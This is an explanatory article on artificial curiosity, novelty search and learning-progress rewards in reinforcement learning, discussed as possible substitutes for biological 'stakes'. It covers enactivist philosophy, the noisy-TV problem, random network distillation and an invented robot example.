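# Artificial curiosity, novelty search and interestingness models as substitutes for having stakes

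## What stakes are said to do, and what a substitute would have to do

Artificial curiosity is a family of methods that get a computer program to explore by giving it a numerical reward for meeting data it failed to predict, or for getting better at predicting. Novelty search is an evolutionary method that keeps candidates whose behavior differs from that of earlier ones, regardless of what they achieve. A model of interestingness is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of human text) that developers use to judge which tasks or ideas people would find interesting. All three address roughly the same situation, in which a system could do far more things than it will ever have time to try and nobody has told it which are worth trying.

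Animals face that situation too, and one common account of how they cope starts from the fact that they can be harmed and die. Warmth, food and the smell of a cat matter to a mouse because its life depends on them. Stakes, in this sense, are outcomes that are good or bad for the system itself, above all whether it continues to exist. A chess program has no obvious stakes, since losing does it no harm. Artificial curiosity and related methods might substitute for stakes by ranking what such a system should pursue. Whether they can depends on what stakes do for an animal, or at least on what philosophers have claimed they do.

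### The relevance problem

The claim grew out of the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while using formal logic to represent actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, one stating that painting an object changes its colour and the other that moving an object changes its position. These rules do not imply that an object just painted blue is still blue after someone carries it into the garden. The programmer has to add a formula for each property that an action leaves unchanged, which means almost M × N formulae for M actions and N properties. Logicians have since found workable ways to express the general assumption that things stay as they are, and the narrow problem no longer troubles them much.

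Philosophers took up a broader version, which has proved harder. If a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard, it has to update its record of where the cup is. The teapot has not moved and the room is no warmer, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knew as much as a person could not check every fact in its memory each time it moved. Telling it to check only the relevant facts does not help, because relevance depends on what the robot is doing. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot if the robot is making tea, and that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

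In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler's two-part statement of this broad problem from 2005. The first part is how a "nonmagical" system can take account of the changes in the world that matter, and of the unchanged things that matter, while ignoring everything else. The second is how the system can retrieve, and if necessary revise, only those of its beliefs that bear on what it is doing now. Both are versions of the relevance problem, which is how a system picks out what matters from endlessly many facts and possible actions.

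Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains why the natural engineering answer, giving the system rules of thumb about what is relevant when, doesn't remove the difficulty. The system needs further rules to work out which rules of thumb apply, then more rules to work out which of those apply, and so on. Wheeler borrows an illustration from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated the relevant features from irrelevant shadows, and to do that it needs a wider setting in which faces are expected. Pointing out that people get by with shortcuts doesn't solve the problem, because a shortcut that discards options without regard to relevance has no particular tendency to keep the right ones.

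For decades AI researchers avoided the problem by working in closed worlds such as chess, where the designer can list in advance everything that could be relevant. Wheeler expected the same strategies to fail in open worlds. Programs trained on human text now cope with much more open situations than he had in mind, which raises the question of where their standards of relevance come from.

In the tea-cup example, the task largely determines which consequences are relevant. One consequence matters for making tea and another for cleaning. Without a task, the robot has no basis for preferring the pot to the shelf, or either of them to the pattern on the wallpaper. Artificial curiosity and related methods have to work without a task.

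### Why precariousness might solve it

Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher of biology, compared living things with self-steering machines, such as a torpedo that homes in on a ship. The torpedo senses and moves, and an observer can describe it as having a goal, but Jonas denied that sensing and moving amount to purpose. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, quote his reason: a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas for an organism "to be going is its very existence". They call the machine's condition "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". For example, a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, but a bacterium is no longer a living thing once its chemistry has stopped.

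Precariousness is the condition of a system that would cease to exist if it stopped acting to maintain itself. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, define it more exactly in two steps. The first is operational closure, which a network of processes has when each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. One process enables another if stopping the first would also stop the second. A living cell is operationally closed because its membrane keeps the cell's chemicals together so that they can react, and the reactions produce the material that repairs the membrane. Trivial systems can also be operationally closed without being precarious. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by fixed rules, neighbouring cells can hold one another in an unchanging state for ever, with nothing at risk.

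So they add a second condition, that every process in the network must stop or run down without the network's support. A process that outside conditions alone would keep going is not precarious. A system that meets both conditions is constantly decaying, and it lasts only because each part's activity holds off the decay of the others. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, have since divided precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate all three with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton.

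The argument from precariousness to relevance is that a system that must keep acting to exist will meet things that help it continue and things that hinder it. If it can also detect whether it is being helped or hindered and adjust, it can sort what it meets by a standard that nobody had to supply. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) uses the example of a bacterium that swims towards compounds it can digest and away from substances that block its metabolism. The bacterium does not first record neutral facts about the water and then look up which of them are important.

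There is some evidence that metabolism itself does part of the sorting. Di Paolo and Thompson report that some species of bacteria are not attracted to chemicals that resemble a nutrient but cannot feed them, even though these chemicals excite their sensors. A sceptic could attribute this to natural selection, which would favour bacteria that ignore useless look-alikes. The finding supports a link between metabolism and behaviour, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the nutrient means something to the bacterium.

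### Froese and Ziemke's two requirements

Froese and Ziemke asked what a machine would need in order to have a point of view of this kind. They examined embodied AI, the school of robotics that builds robots to sense and act directly in the world instead of relying on elaborate internal models. They credit the school with real progress but reject one of its design principles, that engineers should give a robot a "value" system, a signal that marks its actions as good or bad.

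Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, that has one input for hunger and another for thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but "thirst" is the experimenter's name for a number. In their view, the robot no more wants to drink than a thermostat cares about room temperature. A value system adds another step between the robot's sensors and its motors, and they see no reason why adding such steps should make anything matter to the robot.

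A second example builds on a robot imagined by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, which roams a table-top and must neither stand still nor fall off. Bourgine and Stewart were willing to call such a robot cognitive. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary third constraint, that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By the same definition, the robot is now cognitive on that side and stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, although only the experimenter's scoring has changed. The objection is convincing for the arbitrary rule but less so for the table's edge, since a fall might wreck the robot. To answer that, Froese and Ziemke need to explain why being wrecked is not a loss for the robot, which the first of their two requirements is meant to do.

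A system has constitutive autonomy if it is capable of "generating its own systemic identity". A cell does this by continually rebuilding the membrane and chemistry that make it a distinct thing. A robot does not, because an engineer assembled it and it will stay assembled whether or not it does anything. But constitutive autonomy provides only a crude standard, by which anything that does not destroy the system is equally acceptable.

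Adaptivity, the second requirement, allows for a system that is doing badly but is not yet dead. The system has to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings according to the limits within which it can survive. In the account Froese and Ziemke take from Ezequiel Di Paolo, a system that comes close enough to such a limit must distinguish tendencies that lead towards it from tendencies that lead away, and act to turn the first kind into the second. An engineer can build adaptivity without constitutive autonomy by choosing a limit and programming a robot to respect it, but the limit is then the engineer's and not the robot's own. Froese and Ziemke think such robots are worth studying.

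Together, these requirements are very demanding. An engineer cannot meet the first by designing the agent directly. Artificial evolution does not meet it either, because a designer still has to specify, at least roughly, the individuals that the algorithm selects among. The remaining option is to set up conditions in which an agent forms itself, which Froese and Ziemke call the "hard problem" of their approach. Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that ordinary software could ever meet this requirement. A programmer can write a variable that shrinks over time and label it "health", but this models decay without putting the program at any risk. They leave open whether some other kind of material system could meet the requirement.

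Froese and Ziemke claim that precarious existence gives rise to a meaningful perspective. They concede in a footnote that this does not follow by logic, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. Some biologists would object earlier, to any talk of purpose and valuation. *Living systems*, a comparison of two closely related theories of life, points out that scientists usually consider such talk out of place in explaining nature, and asks whether living things are different enough to justify an exception. The two theories differ on this. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese describe a less demanding route than metabolism. A robot's habits of sensing and moving would form the self-sustaining network, which would give the robot something to maintain.

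Wheeler himself addresses the relevance problem without appealing to mortality. He describes Barbara Webb's robot model of the female cricket, which finds a mate by moving towards the side on which its ear vibrates more strongly. Two nerve cells between ear and legs respond only to a song with the right rhythm, so other sounds have no effect. The robot never has to search for the relevant sound, and it has no stake in finding a mate. But its mechanism serves a single situation, and Wheeler treats moving between an indefinite number of new situations as a separate problem that needs a different sort of mechanism. Webb also copied the rhythm from real crickets, where evolution had set it.

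Defenders of precariousness tend to claim both that stakes pick out what is relevant and that stakes make it matter to the system. The cricket example helps separate these claims. A machine might pick out what is relevant by other means without any of it mattering to the machine.

### Reward and borrowed relevance

Most attempts at the first use reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An extrinsic reward comes from a task or a designer, such as a game score or a point for each parcel delivered. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent's software computes from the agent's own experience or learning, without using a task score. The simplest kind uses prediction error, the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent observed.

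The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because it describes what goes into the reward calculation, while a programmer still chose the formula. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this confusion by asking whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour and where its criteria for success come from. A program that learns from labelled examples depends on people for both, since they supply the labels that define success. A control system, such as a thermostat, tracks how far it is from its target, but someone else set the target. Reinforcement learning adds evaluation over time, because a late reward can count in favour of a much earlier action, but the reward function still comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton think intrinsic rewards reduce this dependence without ending it, though other researchers dispute whether an internal reward can ever be the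 system's own. Rafiee and Sutton also ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest that it could mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

Borrowed relevance is a useful name for standards of importance that a system takes from human text, design or selection. A language model that rates one experiment as more interesting than another takes its standard from the people who wrote its training text. Webb's robot gets its standard from its designers. A program's relevance is also borrowed if its makers run it a hundred times and keep the run they liked best. Borrowing is often a good idea, and people do a great deal of it too. It becomes a limitation in areas nobody has explored, where there may be no human standard to borrow.

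### Four questions for every mechanism

These distinctions suggest four questions to put to any proposed substitute for stakes.

1. Does it rank options when no task is set? If every option gets the same score, the relevance problem is untouched.
2. Where do its standards come from? They may come from a formula, from human writing, from a person choosing among results, or from the system's own need to keep going.
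3. Does what it ranks highly turn out to be worth pursuing, and by whose judgement? A method can look excellent to its designers and poor to anyone else.
4. Does the outcome matter to the system?

A mechanism can do well on some of these and badly on others. Rolling dice can rank any list, so it passes the first, but it does nothing for the third. If Jonas was right, a bacterium does well on the fourth, but its standards cover only its own needs. Experiments can settle a good deal about the first three, but the fourth is harder to test because a robot with a survival instinct might behave identically to one with a good imitation of it.

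### A robot left overnight

The comparison is easier with an invented case, in which a company leaves a mobile robot in a building overnight without instructions. The robot can reach five things: a screen showing static; a dark, empty corner; an undocumented device whose readings follow a rule the robot could learn; a shelf of cups that it can rearrange endlessly; and a slow leak near its charging point. The robot's software predicts what its sensors will register. After each visit, it calculates the prediction error on a scale where 0 means its predictions were exactly right.

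| What the robot attends to | Error, visit 1 | Error, visit 2 | Error, visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen of static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dark, empty corner | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undescribed device | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Shelf of cups | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Slow leak | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The static is random, so watching it longer doesn't improve the robot's predictions. Nothing happens in the corner, so the robot has nothing left to learn there. The device starts out almost as unpredictable as the static, but the robot is working out its rule. The figures for the cups are for one arrangement, and the robot can always make a new one, which raises the error again. The leak drips fairly regularly, and the robot's predictions of it hardly change.

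If the robot's only reward is a point for each parcel delivered, the reward can't guide it during the night, because there are no parcels and all five options score zero. The owner, arriving in the morning, would certainly have wanted it to attend to the leak. The owner couldn't advise it about the device, since nobody knows what the device measures or whether its rule is worth knowing.

The leak is also the closest thing in the building to a threat to the robot's survival. If the water reaches the charging point, the robot will run down and stop. People dispute whether that would be bad for the robot or only for its owner, since on Froese and Ziemke's account a robot without power is still the same robot. The error figures record how well the robot predicts the dripping, but contain no information about what the water will do to the charger.

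## Curiosity as a reward for surprise

The oldest form of artificial curiosity uses prediction errors, like those in the robot's table, as the reward, so an agent gets more reward the worse its predictions are.

### How the reward works

An encoder, usually a neural network, turns what the agent observes, such as a camera image, into a shorter list of numbers called features. A second network, the forward model, takes the current observation and the agent's next action and predicts the features of the next observation. The agent then acts, the encoder processes what the agent now observes, and the reward is the squared difference between the predicted features and the actual ones:

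r_t = ‖ f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1}) ‖²

Here x_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the action, φ is the encoder and f is the forward model. The double bars mean that the program subtracts the two lists number by number, squares each difference and adds the results. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the encoder produces (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25.

The forward model trains on each new observation, which reduces its errors, while the reinforcement-learning algorithm steers the agent towards places where those errors are large. A predictable place therefore soon stops yielding reward, and the agent goes elsewhere.

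In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". The paper summarises an idea from his slightly earlier work, reinforcing a controller whenever its world model's predictions fail to match reality. As the model improves, the reinforcement fades, which Schmidhuber describes as the controller getting "bored" with the situation.

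Predicting camera images is much harder than predicting the states of a small artificial world. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues revived the idea in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) by having the agent predict learned features of the images instead of raw pixels, which made it practical. They tested it in a 3D game with nine rooms, where the only task reward came from finding a vest. When agents started about 350 steps from the vest, neither an agent without curiosity nor one whose curiosity depended on predicting raw pixels ever found it. The agent with learned features found it in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. In Super Mario Bros., with no reward from the game, their agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level, but it got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses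 to jump.

For the robot left overnight, this reward is highest for the static, where the error stays at 0.90, while the device's error falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Squaring the errors would not change their order. The dark corner ranks last, though an agent built to minimise surprise would rank it first. The reward therefore ranks the options without a task, but the robot can learn nothing from the top-ranked option.

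### Fifty-four environments without a score

Before 2018, researchers mostly used curiosity to supplement a task reward, and nobody had systematically studied agents rewarded only by curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran such agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two mazes, a juggling task, a walking robot called Ant, and a version of Pong in which curious agents controlled both paddles.

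The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to evaluate them. They also didn't receive the end-of-episode signal, which normally marks the end of a game for the learning software. That signal can reveal the goal. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will also achieve a high score.

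The study compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, random features, features from a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images), and the inverse-dynamics features that Pathak and colleagues had used. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. For most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere.

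Some agents did much better than random button presses, which are an easy baseline to beat. The Mario agent, trained on 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The two curious Pong players learned to keep rallies going so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

In other games, pursuing curiosity did not reliably raise the score. Curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones, and Burda and colleagues cite Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples. In ordinary Pong, against the built-in opponent, the agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces of the ball rather than points. A person who wanted a good Pong player would count that as a failure, although the agent was doing what its reward formula encouraged.

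### Why the agents avoided dying

The agents in this study also learned to stay alive, although their reward had no term for survival. In these games, dying sends the agent back to the beginning, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so it earns little reward there. Burda and colleagues describe death as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". In Breakout, losing the last life replaces a half-destroyed wall of bricks, which produces complicated patterns, with the same complete wall the game started with.

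Pathak and colleagues had already seen their Mario agent dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so. Their result is harder to interpret because death cut off further reward, which gives any reward-seeking program an incentive to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues ruled out that explanation by letting rewards continue after each death.

The remaining behaviour looks like self-preservation, but it depends entirely on what comes after death. If each death led to a level the agent had never seen, the same formula would reward dying. Curiosity can also draw an agent towards danger, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found with a related reward in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in the game Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates and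 stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

They compare the agent to a player called Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what might be a secret room. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar opening. Likewise, the agent's networks keep everything they have learned after a game over. In Froese and Ziemke's terms, the agent is not precarious. Anyone who watched the Breakout agent without knowing its reward might reasonably conclude that it cared about staying alive, so avoiding death is weak evidence that a system has stakes.

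### Novelty that designers had already arranged

Burda and colleagues did not expect curiosity to produce such good scores. They attribute the scores to game designers, who are good at guiding players through an environment by arranging what comes next. In a typical platform game, new scenery lies beyond the next obstacle, so a player who only wants to see something new still has to learn to jump to reach it.

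Pathak and colleagues' Mario experiments give this some support. Agents that practised on the first level before moving to the second got past a distance of 600 about 43% of the time. Agents trained only on the second level did so about 28% of the time, even though they had more training in total. Pathak and colleagues point out that the game's designers put the easier level first so that human players can build up their skills.

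If the explanation is right, much of the relevance in these results came from the games' designers. The reward formula contains no human opinion about what counts as progress, but the designers had built their opinions into the games, so an agent that followed novelty also followed their plan. This influence is easy to miss because it isn't in the code or the training signal.

The explanation is still a conjecture, because the study did not compare designed environments with undesigned ones. It fits the poor results in games where exploring has little to do with scoring. It fits the Ant robot less well, because the robot developed a walking-like movement without a sequence of levels to guide it. But that evidence is weak. The robot could wander in any direction, so distance along the track, the usual measure, was of little use, and the researchers relied mainly on video. In the overnight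 building, nobody has arranged the screen, the device and the leak so that surprise leads to anything useful.

### How features settle what can be surprising

Designers also influence a curious agent by choosing, before training, what kind of features its encoder produces. The agent can only be surprised by differences that those features capture. Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, kept all the important information and did not change during training. None of the four kinds they tested was certain to have all three properties.

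Raw pixels keep everything, so small irrelevant details can dominate the prediction error. The autoencoder's features keep what helps to rebuild the picture, which may include noise. Random features come from a network that the researchers initialise at random and never train. They are stable but may lose something important. Before computing any features, Burda and colleagues converted every image to greyscale and shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels, so a change that affected only colour could not surprise any of their agents.

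Inverse-dynamics features involve the most explicit judgement about importance. They come from training a network to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took in between. The features tend to omit whatever doesn't help with that inference. Pathak and colleagues motivate the method with the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The exact position of each leaf is almost impossible to predict, so an agent that predicted pixels would stay curious about the leaves indefinitely.

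They sort everything that can change an observation into three groups: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it, and things that do neither, such as the leaves. They say good features should represent the first two groups and ignore the third, because the agent "has no incentive to know about" things of no consequence to it. This rule is sensible for a game-playing program, but it is also a view about what deserves attention, and people don't generally follow it. They are curious about distant galaxies, for example, which belong in the third group.

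The method may not follow the rule either. A vehicle with another driver belongs in the second group, but its movements are little help in working out which action the agent has just taken, so training does little to make the network represent them. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that these features can miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The leak near the charging point is one example, since it drips in the same way whether the robot turns left or right. Features that left out the static would probably leave out the leak as well, even though the leak could disable the robot.

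Human choices matter even more when an agent works with text, software or scientific ideas. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, observes that in games and robotics the environment supplies a default prediction target, the next state. A language-model agent that investigates a scientific field has no such default, so someone has to decide which hypotheses or mechanisms it should try to predict. The paper argues that a fully curious agent would make that decision itself. It also criticizes some recent "curiosity" rewards for language models for measuring how unusual the model's own output is instead of how well the model predicts its environment.

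### The noisy TV

The static in the overnight building is a version of the noisy-TV problem, a standard thought experiment in which a surprise-seeking agent is drawn to randomness from which it can learn nothing. Suppose a lamp is on (1) or off (0) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the agent watches. A lamp that alternates between on and off might also start with an error of 0.25, but the error drops to zero once the agent's model has learned the pattern, so only the random lamp continues to yield a reward.

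Burda and colleagues make the point more generally using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Squared error is the special case in which the model assumes a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. Even when the model is perfect, its average surprisal equals the entropy of the event, which measures how random the event is. An agent that maximises surprisal will therefore seek out the most random events it can find. Schmidhuber had recognised this problem in 1991 and proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead of its errors.

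Pathak and colleagues tested their features by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent achieved a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting version did much worse. But the noise in that test did not depend on the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues placed a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Changes on the screen now carried information about the agent's actions, so inverse-dynamics training would tend to preserve them in the features.

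The maze's only task reward was at the far end. Without the television, agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without curiosity never found it. Adding the television drastically slowed learning for agents using either inverse-dynamics or random features, though some eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

The noisy-television problem also occurred in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. When Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for failing to predict what came next, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It could never predict whether its next step at the boundary would take it across, so it kept earning reward.

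### Random network distillation

Their own method, random network distillation, avoids this by giving the agent a different prediction problem. A target network with fixed random settings converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list. The reward is the predictor's squared error, which should be high for unfamiliar observations and fall as the predictor trains on similar ones.

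The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the prediction problem contains no randomness. The agent no longer predicts the results of its actions, and the reward measures how unfamiliar the current observation is. At the boundary between the two rooms, both possible outcomes soon become familiar, and the reward fades.

Montezuma's Revenge was a hard test because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents rewarded with both the game score and the new bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 3,700 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The agent rewarded for failing to predict what came next averaged 400. Burda and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to beat average human performance on the game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run visited all 24 rooms of the first level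 and completed it. Even without the game score, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

The method helped far less in some other games. In Pitfall! it averaged −3 points, compared with 6,464 for people, and in Private Eye it averaged 8,666, compared with 69,571. It also had limits in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has six locked doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut. The novelty bonus did too little to encourage this, and the agent only rarely found the solution by chance.

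Random network distillation doesn't fully solve the problem of noise either. A given frame of static always has the same target output, but in practice no frame appears twice, so each one can look unfamiliar. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an agent using the method spent roughly two to four times as long in a noisy-TV room as a goal-seeking agent did. Noise had a modest effect on performance in that test, reducing success by about 11% for the agent using distillation and 8% for the goal-seeking agent.

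The method can also have the opposite fault and give low rewards for unfamiliar things, as if they were familiar. Burda and colleagues (2018) considered whether the predictor might learn to imitate the target everywhere, even on images it had never seen, and concluded from a test with handwritten digits that ordinary training would not cause this. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that it can. They trained the two networks on points arranged in a ring, and the reward was low in the middle of the ring, where there had been no data, because the predictor's output there was close to the target's.

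Jeong and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that the novelty reward persists only where the target's output varies across inputs in ways the predictor can't easily extrapolate. So they replaced the random target network with a set of random waves, using shorter waves to make nearby inputs count as more different. This improved results on several benchmarks, but it also let the designer set how different something must be to count as new. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of distance depends on the task. They add that features from a previously trained network carry over that training's emphasis, which helps only if it suits the new purpose.

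### Subtracting the noise

A more direct remedy is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and subtract it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) gives the forward model a second output, which estimates how much the next observation will vary at random. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of that estimate. In one test, the model received an image of a handwritten 0 followed by the same image again, or a 1 followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Ordinary prediction error kept giving a much larger reward for the random pairs, but with the correction the rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal. In small grid worlds with a television that the agent could trigger, only the corrected agent explored to a significant extent.

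In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a separate network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can. The reward is the model's current error minus the critic's estimate. They expected the critic to learn faster than the model, because estimating how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it. In their test, the critic came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 of 35,000 steps.

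The test world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always displayed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half displayed a new random pattern on every visit. Bhaskara and Wang measured how well the agent's model had learned the fixed patterns, which were the only ones it could learn.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half |
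|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the displayed pattern | 6.84 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

Raw curiosity did about three times as badly as wandering at random, because the agent spent nearly all its time among the random patterns. The choice of input mattered a great deal for random network distillation, which failed almost completely when it received the displayed patterns but did slightly better than random when it received the agent's position. The experimenters knew that position was the useful input because they had put the noise in the patterns. An agent in an unfamiliar place would have nobody to tell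 it which input to use. The critic had the same advantage because it also worked from the agent's position. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested it only in this simple world.

An agent can also recognise noise by training an ensemble of forward models and receiving a reward when their predictions disagree. Once the agent has seen enough static, the models all predict roughly the same average, so the disagreement disappears even though every prediction is wrong. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared methods in three kinds of grid world where the agent's own actions could set off a noisy television. Methods without an ensemble, including random network distillation, fell to almost no successes, while the ensemble methods kept succeeding throughout training.

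Joseph and colleagues also changed what the ensemble rewards. Their agent plans by imagining short sequences of actions, and an ordinary disagreement reward can count the same gap in its knowledge at every step of a plan. They subtract the disagreement that earlier steps have already covered. In one noise-free maze, this produced about ten times as many successes as the ordinary ensemble reward. In another, a rival method that rewards variety had about twice as many successes as theirs. Ensembles also take more computation, since every model needs training. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which uses learning progress as the reward instead, still describes robust exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem.

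A good estimate of the noise would change the overnight robot's ranking a lot. Suppose the irreducible error is 0.90 for the static, 0.17 for the leak, 0.01 for the corner and zero for the device and the cups. After this correction, the static earns nothing on the third visit. Neither does the leak, which had ranked just below the device on raw error. The robot has already learned as much about both as its model can. The device earns 0.20. The cups earn 0.05 if the robot leaves them alone, but a new arrangement might bring that back to 0.30. The robot would then do better by rearranging cups than by studying the device, and it could go on doing so all night.

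## Learning progress and compression progress as rewards

Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal, to reward improvement instead of error, needs no estimate of the noise. Learning progress is the recent change in how well an agent predicts something or performs a task. For prediction, the simplest formula is:

r = e_before − e_after

Here e_before is the agent's error before its latest round of learning and e_after is its error afterwards. An agent that predicts badly and isn't improving earns nothing, and neither does one that already predicts perfectly. For the robot left overnight, the errors on its three visits give these rewards:

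| What the robot attends to | Reward after visit 2 | Reward after visit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen of static | 0 | 0 |
| Dark, empty corner | 0 | 0 |
| Undescribed device | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shelf of cups (one arrangement) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Slow leak | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The static ranked first on raw error but now ties with the dark corner. The device yields the most reward both times, and the leak yields almost none.

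The formula doesn't specify which errors to compare. If the robot walks from the static to the corner, its error drops from 0.90 to 0.01, and a program that compared these two errors would give it a reward of 0.89 for turning away from the screen. The program has to compare errors within the same activity, which requires dividing the robot's experience into activities.

### Robots on a play mat

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built a robot whose software made that division itself. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes the set-up, known as the Playground Experiment. A four-legged robot sat on an infant's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. It could turn its head, open and close its mouth while crouching, rock a leg and make sounds. A second robot imitated those sounds, but only when the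 first robot was looking at it.

One part of the software predicted the result of each movement. Another grouped similar situations and movements into regions and tracked how quickly the prediction error was falling in each. It kept dividing the regions to separate what the robot was learning quickly from what it was learning slowly. The robot usually chose a movement from a region with high recent progress, but sometimes tried others, which let it discover new sources of progress.

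In every run, the robot's behaviour developed in stages. It typically began with random movements, then tried various actions on the objects, and finally settled on actions that suited particular objects. By the end it could push or grasp things and hold simple vocal exchanges with the other robot. Nobody had programmed the stages, and their order sometimes differed between runs with identical settings.

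Oudeyer and colleagues explain the stages with four imaginary activities. One is already predictable, one will never be, and the other two are learnable at different speeds. An agent that seeks progress ignores the first two, works on whichever of the others it is learning faster, and switches when its progress levels off. It therefore tends to move from easier to harder activities without measuring difficulty.

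The researchers contributed a good deal to this outcome by choosing the movements and sensors, placing on the mat one object to bite and one to hit, and programming a partner that responded to sounds. Nearly everything the robot could learn was something a person might want it to learn. The experiment shows that learning progress can sensibly order a small set of worthwhile activities, which is much easier than finding them among endless worthless ones.

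Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that brains may also treat learning progress as a reward. They cite experiments in which monkeys preferred a cue that told them whether a large or small reward was coming, even though knowing didn't change its size. In a later experiment, monkeys gave up some juice to see such a cue, and different groups of brain cells responded to the information and to the juice. This suggests that even an animal that has to eat values information partly independently of food. These experiments are weaker evidence that learning progress itself is rewarding, since the monkeys kept choosing the informative cue after they had learned what it meant.

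### Learning Progress Monitoring

Tracking progress region by region is harder when an agent sees camera images and almost never sees the same one twice. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces, uses two neural networks instead. The first predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, estimates how large an error the previous version of the first network would typically have made in the same situation. The reward is:

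r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − log(error_t)

Here o_t is the observation, a_t is the action, g is the error model's estimate of the logarithm of the old error, and error_t is the current mean squared error. After each action, the program stores the new error in a short queue. Periodically it updates both networks, training the error model only on the errors in the queue, so that the error model stays one version behind. For static, the old and new errors are about the same, so the reward stays close to zero.

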